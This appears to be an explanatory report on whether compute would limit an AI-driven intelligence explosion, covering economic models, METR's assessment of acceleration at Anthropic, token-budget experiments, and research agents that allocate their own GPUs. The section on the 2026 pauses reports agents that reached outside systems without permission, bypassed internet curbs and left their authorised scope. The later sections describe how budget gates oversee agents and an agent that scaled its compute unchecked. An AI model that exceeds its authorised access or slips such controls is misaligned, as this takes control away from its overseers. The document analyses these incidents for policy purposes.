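Before Whitfill and Wu published their estimates, people in this debate had to use estimates of r from other industries. In a blog post that Davidson quotes, Epoch AI thought that experiments and insight may well be complements, in which case a software feedback loop could run only until compute became the bottleneck. It acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate for AI research. As an example, it used a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, which found an elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, equivalent to an r of about −0.4. Epoch AI thought complementarity of this strength would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

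Davidson couldn't tell exactly how Epoch AI had arrived at the tenfold figure, but he reconstructed the argument with the CES formula. With a = 0.5 and r = −0.4, progress can never exceed about 6 times today's pace. He had heard that economists' estimates of r run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. Most of these values would rule out a software intelligence explosion, or at least a very dramatic one.

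He thinks the true ceiling is higher, mainly because AI research offers several routes to progress. If large experiments are scarce, researchers can extrapolate from small ones, design better experiments, generate better data or improve the software around a model. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks every route. A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so estimates from manufacturing may exaggerate the bottleneck.

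Davidson also finds the low ceilings implausible in their own right. With r at −0.4, trillions of the best researchers imaginable could speed up progress only sixfold. That seems too low to him and the AI researchers he consulted, because they could think of many uses for that much talent, such as optimising every part of the software or stopping unpromising runs early. This is an intuition about a situation nobody has seen, and Davidson points out that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

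Another reason is that economists' estimates describe what happens when a firm hires more workers, while AI systems may also become cleverer and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Estimates over longer periods also tend to put r closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that firms eventually invent ways of working that suit whatever inputs they have plenty of. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast AI systems might reorganise their research in days or weeks.

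He concludes that r most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Forethought's earlier report, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, had assumed 0, which he now considers slightly too high. He expects compute to matter little early in an explosion and possibly a lot later. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%, defining an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware.

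"Little" may be an understatement for the early stage. With a thousand times today's labour, F is about 32 if r is 0 and about 10 if r is −0.2, so the speed of research could differ by a factor of about three even within Davidson's preferred range.

For someone deciding whether to limit compute, the two sides are closer than they look, because both imply that a limit would work. Their ceilings range from 6 to infinity, but with a hundred times the labour, halving experiment compute reduces research effort by 46% at Epoch AI's r of −0.4, 40% at −0.2 and 29% at 0. A limit on experiments loses most of its effect only if r is clearly positive, as in Whitfill and Wu's first estimate.

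### Far outside the data

Davidson also objects to using the CES function at all for changes this large. The studies that estimate r typically observe the labour-to-capital ratio changing by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. Economists like the function mainly because it is mathematically convenient, and he knows of no evidence that it holds over such a range.

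The recent history of AI is already hard to reconcile with it. The formula treats its two inputs alike, so when r is negative, a fixed amount of labour also caps how much extra compute can raise research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Even at the fourfold rate, compute grows about a million-fold in ten years. Suppose that experiment compute grew as fast, that labour grew a hundredfold, and that the two counted equally at the start. Then 1% more compute would now raise research effort by only about 0.02% if r were −0.4, or about 0.14% if r were −0.2.

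A company that minimises its costs spends on each input in proportion to these effects, so compute should by now make up about 2% or 14% of research budgets. In another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, researchers' salaries make up only about a third of the cost of developing models, and hardware presumably makes up most of the rest. Raw compute and labour therefore can't have been complements in this simple way for the whole decade.

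Those who think compute is a bottleneck can reply that the formula should count experiments near the frontier instead of compute. Davidson says the number of these experiments has fallen significantly over ten years, because training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute. He argues that this counts against the bottleneck, since algorithms kept improving anyway. It is evidence against perfect complements, but weaker evidence against a milder form of complementarity, because some of the measured improvement in algorithms may depend on ever-larger training runs.

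The history of particular inventions is also inconclusive. Josephson (2025) argued in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the most important algorithmic advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replied that researchers first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale. The commenter conceded that the versions in modern models probably owe something to larger experiments, but questioned how much those refinements add. Both accounts could be true if small experiments produce the ideas and large ones show which are worth building into a large model. In that case, laboratories under a cap on experiment compute would still have plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell which ones work at scale.

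### The Jones-style model

The CES function describes a single period, in which so much compute and so much labour yield so much research. To follow a feedback loop over many periods, economists start from a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, which Cunningham and colleagues write as

dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The equation has the same form as Whitfill and Wu's, with φ equal to 1 − β and labour in place of F. In the original version, L is human labour, and progress slows unless a field keeps adding researchers, as industries from agriculture to semiconductors have done.

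AI changes this because better algorithms let the same chips run more or better researchers. If agents do all the work, L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β), where c is a constant. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β and slows if it is smaller. Chan and colleagues call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. Their estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is more than ten times as fast as it was at the start.

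This version leaves out experiments, but compute still strongly affects the pace of progress because the agents run on chips. The constant c is proportional to the agents' compute raised to the power λ, so halving that compute stretches the whole timetable by a factor of 2^λ. At λ = 1.40 that factor is 2.6, and the 17 months become about 45. The cap would only delay progress, because whether progress accelerates at all depends on λ and β, and the number of chips affects neither.

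The conditions for an explosion become stricter when the model includes experiments again. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute and labour are substitutes, an explosion again requires λ to exceed β. If they are complements, extra labour eventually adds nothing, and an explosion requires φ to be above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as a field advances. They consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone would then have been enough to set off an explosion. That result assumes that research compute is fixed and leaves out better algorithms that reduce the compute each experiment needs. If experiments can stay the same size while algorithms improve, a company can run more of them on the same chips, so compute limits progress less.

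The estimates behind the 17 months are uncertain. The 90% ranges for the three areas are wide, with one running from 0.38 to 2.7, and all of them include values close to 1, where the acceleration disappears or takes far longer. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, which contradicts the idea that researchers partly duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by counting people who had published papers, so the true labour input may have grown faster or slower than their counts. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such models on fields growing by a few percent a year, far slower than the growth considered here.

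Ho and Whitfill's estimates of the returns to research effort, 1.2 to 1.9, are likely biased upward because companies were expanding their compute very quickly throughout the period studied. If some of the improvement in algorithms depended on that expansion, the estimates include progress that came from chips rather than from researchers. With the chip supply fixed, the returns would be lower, and a cap on compute might then do more than delay progress.

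Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each gain in AI capability raises research productivity, without choosing a production function. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. By their rough calculation, acceleration sustains itself without more compute or staff if one extra point on the index raises R&D productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and is rising. A shortage of experiment compute would make this percentage fall over time, because better agents would add less and less. The estimate relies partly on engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, and it omits what laboratories spend on running agents for research, because none have published a figure.

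### The judgement of the September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* finds the evidence on compute mixed, a judgment that carries some weight because Davidson and senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the paper. Chan and colleagues write that the limited data suggest a software-driven explosion is not possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Better algorithms wouldn't help in that case, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. The evidence for this conclusion is Whitfill and Wu's study, particularly its second estimate, which assumes that every company kept the same ratio of research compute to training compute.

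Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether experiments have to grow in this way. Small experiments can mislead, but since at least 2020 researchers have used scaling laws to extrapolate some results from very small models. These equations predict how a model's performance improves as its size, data and compute increase. More research might extend such predictions to other kinds of result, and a large workforce of agents could do some of that research.

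Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how much a lack of compute limits their research and how they divide R&D spending among people, compute for experiments and compute for running agents. Laboratories presumably already have most of the spending figures in their accounts. Measuring how much a lack of compute limits their research would require experiments like those Cunningham and colleagues propose, and no laboratory has published one.

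## What measurements and pauses show about compute as a limit

Without such experiments, the best evidence from inside a company comes from an outside review, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published their findings on 5 November. They wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether any shortage was about to stop it.

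Anthropic gave METR's reviewers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute, the history of improvements in algorithms, and spending on inference for agents. The reviewers also interviewed about 15 key staff. The blogger thezvi quotes their assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI). METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, although AI companies give it access and tokens.

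### A doubling of the pace

On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

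The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress on vaguer work may have been slower. The earlier rate may also have been unusually low, which would exaggerate the acceleration. But some growth rates appeared to have risen further recently. Members of the team disagreed, though most believed the estimate of two.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a number METR calls very uncertain. If progress is twice as fast as before, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. Staff told the reviewers that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions were still small. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

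### Growth in training compute

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae reported this under a Spanish heading that translates as "More AI in development, not more compute". The heading goes further than the finding, because training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and still produced a good part of each year's progress.

*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms make up perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress, with the rest coming from more training compute and data. If the share was 70% and the pace of progress before October 2025 is set at 1.0, algorithms contributed 0.7 and training compute and data contributed 0.3. If training compute and data still contribute 0.3, algorithms must now contribute 1.6 for the total to reach METR's 1.9.

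The last column of the table shows what might happen if Anthropic halved the chips it uses for experiments and agents. Its figures are based on an earlier example, in which people do half of the cognitive labour and halving all the chips cuts research effort by 39%, and on the assumption that algorithms improve in proportion to research effort.

| Contribution to the pace of progress | Before October 2025 | October 2026 | October 2026 with half the research chips |
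|---|---|---|---|
| More training compute and data | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Better algorithms | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

The cut removes about two-thirds of the acceleration, even though growth in training compute caused none of it. This reasoning doesn't depend on the guesses behind the exact numbers. Predicting the effect of a cut requires knowing how much research depends on the present level of compute, whereas METR's finding is about what changed between two periods.

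METR estimates that most of the acceleration came from AI, which runs on chips, so an executive who took those chips away would remove the main cause of the acceleration.

The finding about training compute doesn't show whether Anthropic's experiments got more chips. Anthropic's total supply was changing as xAI handed over its Colossus 1 data centre, and some of those chips could have gone to experiments or agents without making training compute grow faster.

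### What Anthropic redacted

METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. thezvi summarizes the finding as "no clear bottlenecks in the way", but also points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. The public therefore knows little about METR's view of experiment compute beyond its inclusion among these four possible limits.

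Even if METR is right, a shortage can slow research considerably without preventing it. The forecast also presumably depends on Anthropic getting roughly the chips it expects. A cap would reduce that supply, and a company that would have no compute bottleneck with all its planned chips could easily have one with half of them.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, as well as the detailed description of the data they had seen. In a few cases, Anthropic had withheld information from METR entirely because it judged the information too sensitive. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether important findings depended on it, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR concedes that the public has to trust its judgement far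 more than would be ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that sharing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This worry is reasonable, but the causes of the speed-up are also what someone setting a limit on compute most needs to know.

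The cause also matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The change must also plausibly come from AI automating research, rather than from an acceleration in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" it.

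METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, says it is plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold. It agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low.

A threshold like this is awkward to apply when AI labour runs on compute. Suppose Anthropic doubled its pace of research by giving its agents five times as many chips. Automation and the extra compute would both have caused the speedup, and neither would have been enough alone.

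### An estimate from lines of code

Thomas Kwa, also of METR, had earlier approached the question using Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this he estimated "researcher uplift", the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with the other half. With the Cobb-Douglas function, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

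The uplift hardly changes whether code and other work are substitutes or complements. If they are complements, researchers who can code faster move their time to other tasks, so AI must have sped up each hour of coding by much more than eight times to produce eight times the code. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. At an elasticity of 0.5 (complements), the implied speed-up per hour is 23 times and the uplift is 2.75. At an elasticity of 2 (substitutes), the speed-up is 4.8 times and the uplift is 2.91. The uplift is this stable partly by luck, because the growth in code happens to be close to a factor of 7.4, the square of the mathematical constant e.

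Kwa settles on about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. He says that the assumptions and conclusion are his own opinion and that others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no human reviewer did.

Kwa acknowledges that growth in lines of code may overstate the uplift from AI. AI may write more lines to do the same job. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines per task, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold growth by 1.83 lowers the estimated uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. People also use AI to build things they wouldn't have written by hand, and some of these are barely useful.

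In a note on LessWrong, Kwa argues that if other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could at most have doubled, so an eightfold increase rules out such a bottleneck. A reader pointed out that this argument also assumes researchers divide their time to get the most research done, which may amount to assuming that they write no wasted code.

Surveys give much higher figures, but there is good reason to distrust them. Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, although Kwa attributes part of this to inexperience with the tools.

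A faster researcher still has to wait for experiments, so a company speeds up by less than its staff do. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R&D speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes overall progress 1.77 times as fast. That is close to the 1.8 implied by METR's later estimate. The two figures come from different data for different quarters, so the agreement may be a coincidence. If staff really were 12 times as productive, the formula would give a speed-up of almost 4, about twice what METR found. *My picture of the present in AI* used similar reasoning to estimate that engineering was 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast.

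By the same formula, halving compute would slow progress by 27%, from 1.77 to about 1.30 times the old pace. To cancel the whole gain from AI, Anthropic would have to give up about 72% of its compute. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, so a cut that large would only take the company back to what it had about 14 months earlier. The cut needed could be smaller in practice, because the formula treats labour as if it used no chips.

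### Agents with larger and smaller allowances

It is much easier to measure how compute limits a single agent, because an evaluator can change only the agent's token budget. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for recent frontier models, and its *More compute, more capability* reports the results for cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health care.

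| Test | Token budgets compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 1 million and 10 million | Performance about 25% higher |
| Mathematics and academic questions | 1 million and up to 5 million | Performance about 22% higher |
| Narrow cybersecurity tasks | Below and above 10 million | About 8% of tasks solved only at the higher budgets |
| Simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours | Below and above 30 million | No model completed it below 30 million |
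| Time horizon of one recent model on cyber tasks | 2.5 million and 50 million | From about 40 minutes to about 4 hours |
| Time horizon at the frontier on cyber tasks | 2.5 million and 50 million | From about 2 hours to about 14 hours |

A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a given probability, which AISI set at 80%. For frontier models, 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long. If the relationship is smooth between those two points, halving an agent's token allowance shortens its horizon by a little over a third.

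A compute limit affects long tasks first because they need the most tokens. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI compared the time each task takes a person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Token use followed a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These rise more steeply than the power law predicts, so they are best read as loose orders of magnitude.

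Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A fixed token budget therefore limited the newest models most, although they still improved under it.

For a laboratory, this is direct evidence that a token budget limits what each agent can do. The effect depends on whether the limit applies to each task or to the whole pool. With a billion tokens, a manager can run 400 attempts of 2.5 million tokens or 20 attempts of 50 million. If only the pool is capped, the manager can choose the second option and finish a few long tasks. A cap on each task makes long work harder, unless the agent can save its notes and continue under a fresh allowance.

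More tokens did not help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak or absent. In AI research, checking an idea often means training a model, so an agent with plenty of tokens but no chips for experiments would get little feedback, and more tokens might not help it much. A tight quota on experiments could then limit what a laboratory gains from even a very large token budget. However, AISI did not test AI research itself, and success on set tasks is only a rough guide to scientific progress.

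### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused parts of their research after their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission during tests and training. The companies did this to make their work safer, not to measure anything, but each pause withheld something that research normally uses, so its effects are worth examining.

OpenAI's first pause came in stages. On 7 August the company paused internal work on its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever that work did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). The work could presumably restart once it met them. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's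 largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

Other research continued during the pause, and August was OpenAI's record month for experiments per active experimenter. The pause may have contributed to that record, since chips reserved for a delayed training run can run experiments in the meantime. Astra began reaching customers on 3 September, six days after the large run restarted. Epoch AI scored it at 167 on its Capabilities Index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. These figures show no slowdown, but most of Astra's training presumably happened before the pause.

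The September pause went further. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI stopped one training run after an incident on 20 September and then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. A research agent can do very little without tools, so this pause stopped the strongest agents as well as the training runs. Under this wording, OpenAI could still use less capable models as agents and its best models for plain conversation.

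OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and reports up to early October gave no sign that it had resumed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shortage of training time was apparently not the cause. In November The Indian Express still gave March 2028 as OpenAI's target for an automated researcher, though the company's statement may date from before the pause.

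Anthropic's pause was narrower. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, the company said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of simulated tasks on which a model trains) for several weeks. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, so other training evidently continued. These models are among those behind METR's estimate that progress had nearly doubled. If the pause delayed any of them, the delay was too small to see from outside.

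The pause's effect would have been hard to see in any case. If Anthropic had stopped all progress for two weeks, which it did not, METR's 1.9 would have fallen to about 1.83 over a year. A complete stop of eight weeks would have lowered it to about 1.6, still inside METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep their pauses short, so the effect of any pause that a company chooses for itself is unlikely to be visible in benchmark scores.

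The pauses were also a poor test of compute as a limit. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped particular kinds of work, but neither announcement included a limit on chip-hours. Stopping a training run frees its chips for other work. A pause would reduce total research only if the company left those chips idle or used them to serve customers.

OpenAI could learn much more than outsiders about whether chips or AI agents limit its research more, because it already counts agent-workdays and experiments per researcher. Its September pause reduced the supply of AI labour at short notice, while the number of chips presumably stayed about the same. If researchers kept running as many useful experiments with weaker agents, chips were probably the tighter limit, whereas a sharp fall in useful experiments while chips sat idle would suggest that agents were the tighter limit.

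## Research agents that request and schedule their own compute

At Google DeepMind, agents now make some of the decisions about which agents get which chips. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) reports remarks that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Gemini development, made on DeepMind's own podcast. He said that agents control part of the laboratory's compute and use it to run experiments for the next Gemini. DeepMind has not disclosed how large that part is or which experiments it covers, so this could be a small trial or a substantial transfer of control.

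Published systems give agents three degrees of control over compute. Some agents decide how to use a fixed compute budget, some can request more chips as they work, and some divide chips among other agents, as a research manager does.

### Spending a fixed budget

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, gives an agent 40 GPU-hours on one H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. The agent submits its ideas to a second agent, which writes the code and runs the experiments. Nobody approves the individual ideas. Each report includes the GPU-hours used so far.

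*RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an environment in which agents try to improve other models and software enforces their budget. Each run received $500 to spend on services such as training and evaluation. A service checks the agent's remaining balance with a central authorisation service before doing any work, and records the cost afterwards. When the money runs out, the platform stops any training run in progress and refuses further requests that cost money. A person sets the $500 limit and can later read an itemised ledger, which doesn't depend on what the agent reports.

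AIRA2, a research agent from Meta, has a fixed allotment of GPUs. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent which waits for each experiment to finish can test only about 1 to 20 candidate solutions a day on compute-heavy tasks. The system therefore runs up to eight worker agents in parallel, each with its own GPU. A central program keeps a list of solutions and their scores. Whenever a worker is free, the program sends it one solution to improve or two to combine, favouring those with high scores, so no worker waits for another. Each worker keeps the same GPU throughout, which avoids the complexity of dynamic scheduling, and no piece of code may run for more than nine hours.

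Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The scores are average positions on the human leaderboards, where 100 is the top.

| Model and chips | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0, 1 GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, 4 GPUs | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 3.0, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
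| Gemini 3.1, 8 GPUs | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The standard errors are 3 to 4 points, so a manager who halved the allotment from eight chips to four would have seen no clear drop in the score after a day. A cut to one chip would have lowered the score by 15 points. Switching to a newer model on the same eight chips raised it by about 10. The extra chips helped only because the workers built on each other's results. When eight workers started from scratch each time, they reached 65.2 after 72 hours, hardly better than a single chip.

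*Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents more freedom and more chips. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, with eight GPUs each, had 104 hours and a one-sentence instruction to turn a small raw language model into a capable general assistant. The agents raised the model's average score on six kinds of task from 16 to 66, about level with the version its developer had released. A human operator set the goal and the duration and could see every request and transcript, but gave no research advice.

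The campaign cost about $11,800. The agents' own inference made up only 9% of that, so a token budget alone would hardly have limited spending. The agents reached a score of about 60 after spending $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000, so a budget a fifth as large might have bought most of the improvement.

### Asking for more

*Scientist World* (2026) puts a gate called Nexus between research agents and the chips they request, on the grounds that a prompt telling an agent to be careful is not enough to keep it within its budget. This seems wise, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had reached outside systems without permission that year. Nexus checks each job against the project's remaining GPU-hours, its limit on simultaneous use and the pools of chips it may draw on. It rejects any job that breaks one of these limits, without a person having to read the request. Agents can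 also review jobs through Nexus, but if an agent doesn't respond in time, the job continues.

A request in *ScienceFlow* (2026) gives the approver more to judge. The agent submits the command it wants to run, the type and number of chips, the expected running time and memory, and its own hints about the experiment's research value. An automatic check settles the clear cases. For the rest, the approver is a separate language model, which reads the agent's hints along with the other details and can send a request back for replanning.

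*Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) describes an industrial system in which people have a narrow role. Agents request GPUs from a broker, which draws on a shared pool, and release them when idle. Production work can preempt the agents' jobs. Staff can follow all the runs on a shared console, but only deploying a model requires an engineer's approval.

Modal, which sells on-demand GPU time, has published an account of an agent with no gate on its compute. The account advertises Modal's service, but it also openly describes what went wrong. An employee set Claude Code to work on Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to build the best language model that fits into 16 megabytes, and went to sleep. Fifteen hours later, the agent had run 113 experiments and used 238 GPU-hours.

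The agent began with tests on one GPU, then ran about 40 single-GPU experiments in parallel, and later ran its five best designs on eight GPUs each. It requested each increase by changing a parameter in its code, and nobody had to approve it. Then the step that compresses the model began to exceed its time limit. The agent raised the limit from 45 minutes to 60, then to 90, then to two hours, but every run still timed out. These attempts took five and a half hours and over 60 GPU-hours, a quarter of the night's total. The step was slow because it was running on a CPU. After the agent rewrote it for a GPU, the next experiment finished in 52 minutes, including training. When results stopped improving, the agent released all its GPUs unprompted.

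At the rental price Zhou and colleagues use, $3.49 per GPU-hour, the mistake cost a little over $200. A gate like Nexus wouldn't have caught it, since it would have allowed each retry as long as the project had GPU-hours left. A colleague watching the agent would probably have noticed the mistake by about the second timeout.

### Allotting compute among other agents

In *AlphaLab* (2026), an agent called the Strategist proposes and ranks experiments, and worker agents carry them out. An ordinary program, which uses no AI model, submits the jobs to Slurm and gives each freed GPU to the experiment with the highest priority. No person is involved between experiments. The program does not evaluate the research, so in practice the Strategist's ranking determines which experiments get GPUs. A campaign should end after 20 experiments in a row without improvement or when it runs out of the budget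 that people set for it. Every campaign in the study ended because its budget ran out.

*PrimeScientist* (2026) treats dividing effort among research directions as a separate skill. Its agents used a policy for shifting effort as evidence came in, and they matched or outperformed a comparison system on the same budget with fewer attempts.

Work on language models as cluster schedulers is more modest. The survey *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes SchedMate, a system that advises an existing scheduler. It reads source code, logs and records of past jobs to estimate how long a job will take and to cancel bad decisions about which jobs should share hardware. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) lets a model place jobs itself, but tests it on 13 scenarios with four tools each. These systems mostly decide where and when a job runs, which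 is a separate skill from deciding what research deserves chips.

### How well agents judge their own experiments

An agent needs to estimate how much compute an experiment will use and how valuable the result will be. In *ComputeWise*, Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues (2026) studied the first of these using simulated GPUs that replay recorded training runs. They gave eight models research questions with known answers and compared each agent's time with that of a careful schedule for the same task.

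One question was which of nine optimisers (methods for adjusting a model during training) to adopt. Eight could be ruled out within half an hour of training, and a careful engineer would have finished in 4 hours. Claude Opus 5.5 answered correctly but took 19 hours because it ran all 50 available training runs to the end. The tokens cost about $2 and the GPU time about $520. Cluster monitoring would have shown the chips busy 93% of the time.

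Across nine such tasks, 52% of the GPU time went to work needed for the answer, 22% went to unneeded work, and the chips sat idle for the remaining 26%. Pakhomov and colleagues selected only tasks on which agents wasted time, so these figures don't show how much agents waste in general. The attempted remedies increased unneeded work. Telling agents to keep every GPU busy raised its share from 21% to 26%, and giving them a scheduler raised it to 25%. A manager who judges agents by how busy their chips are may therefore encourage waste.

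Agents were also poor at spotting long jobs. One task included an 8.1-hour evaluation that had to start immediately for the whole set to finish on time. Even when Pakhomov and colleagues had agents write a plan first, every plan underestimated this evaluation relative to its other estimates, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. A gate that approves jobs by estimated length would have relied on these estimates.

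*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can estimate the value of an experiment. Models proposed and carried out 288 changes to solutions for eight small machine-learning competitions, and five models then predicted the effect of each change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect linear fit). Under simple statistical assumptions, always picking the idea it ranked highest would yield √0.49, or 70%, of the gain from the best idea available. Using the weakest model's rankings would yield 36%.

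All five models underestimated large effects. A laboratory that ran only ideas whose predicted gain justified the compute would therefore reject some that were worth running. The models did not favour their own ideas, which is reassuring, but they had nothing to gain by doing so, and an agent competing for chips might behave differently.

### METR's expenditure horizon

METR has proposed using an agent's "expenditure horizon" to decide how large its budget should be. This is the budget at which the agent achieves the same improvement as a person spending the same money. The agent achieves more than the person at smaller budgets and less at larger ones.

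METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible on eight H100s. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates of the effort behind each record suggested that a 1% speed-up takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. METR then gave six models access to 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 each.

The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had a horizon of zero because their apparent gains disappeared on retesting. The highest figures were $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, with speed-ups of about 1.5% and 1%. The figures depend heavily on what human progress costs.

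| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
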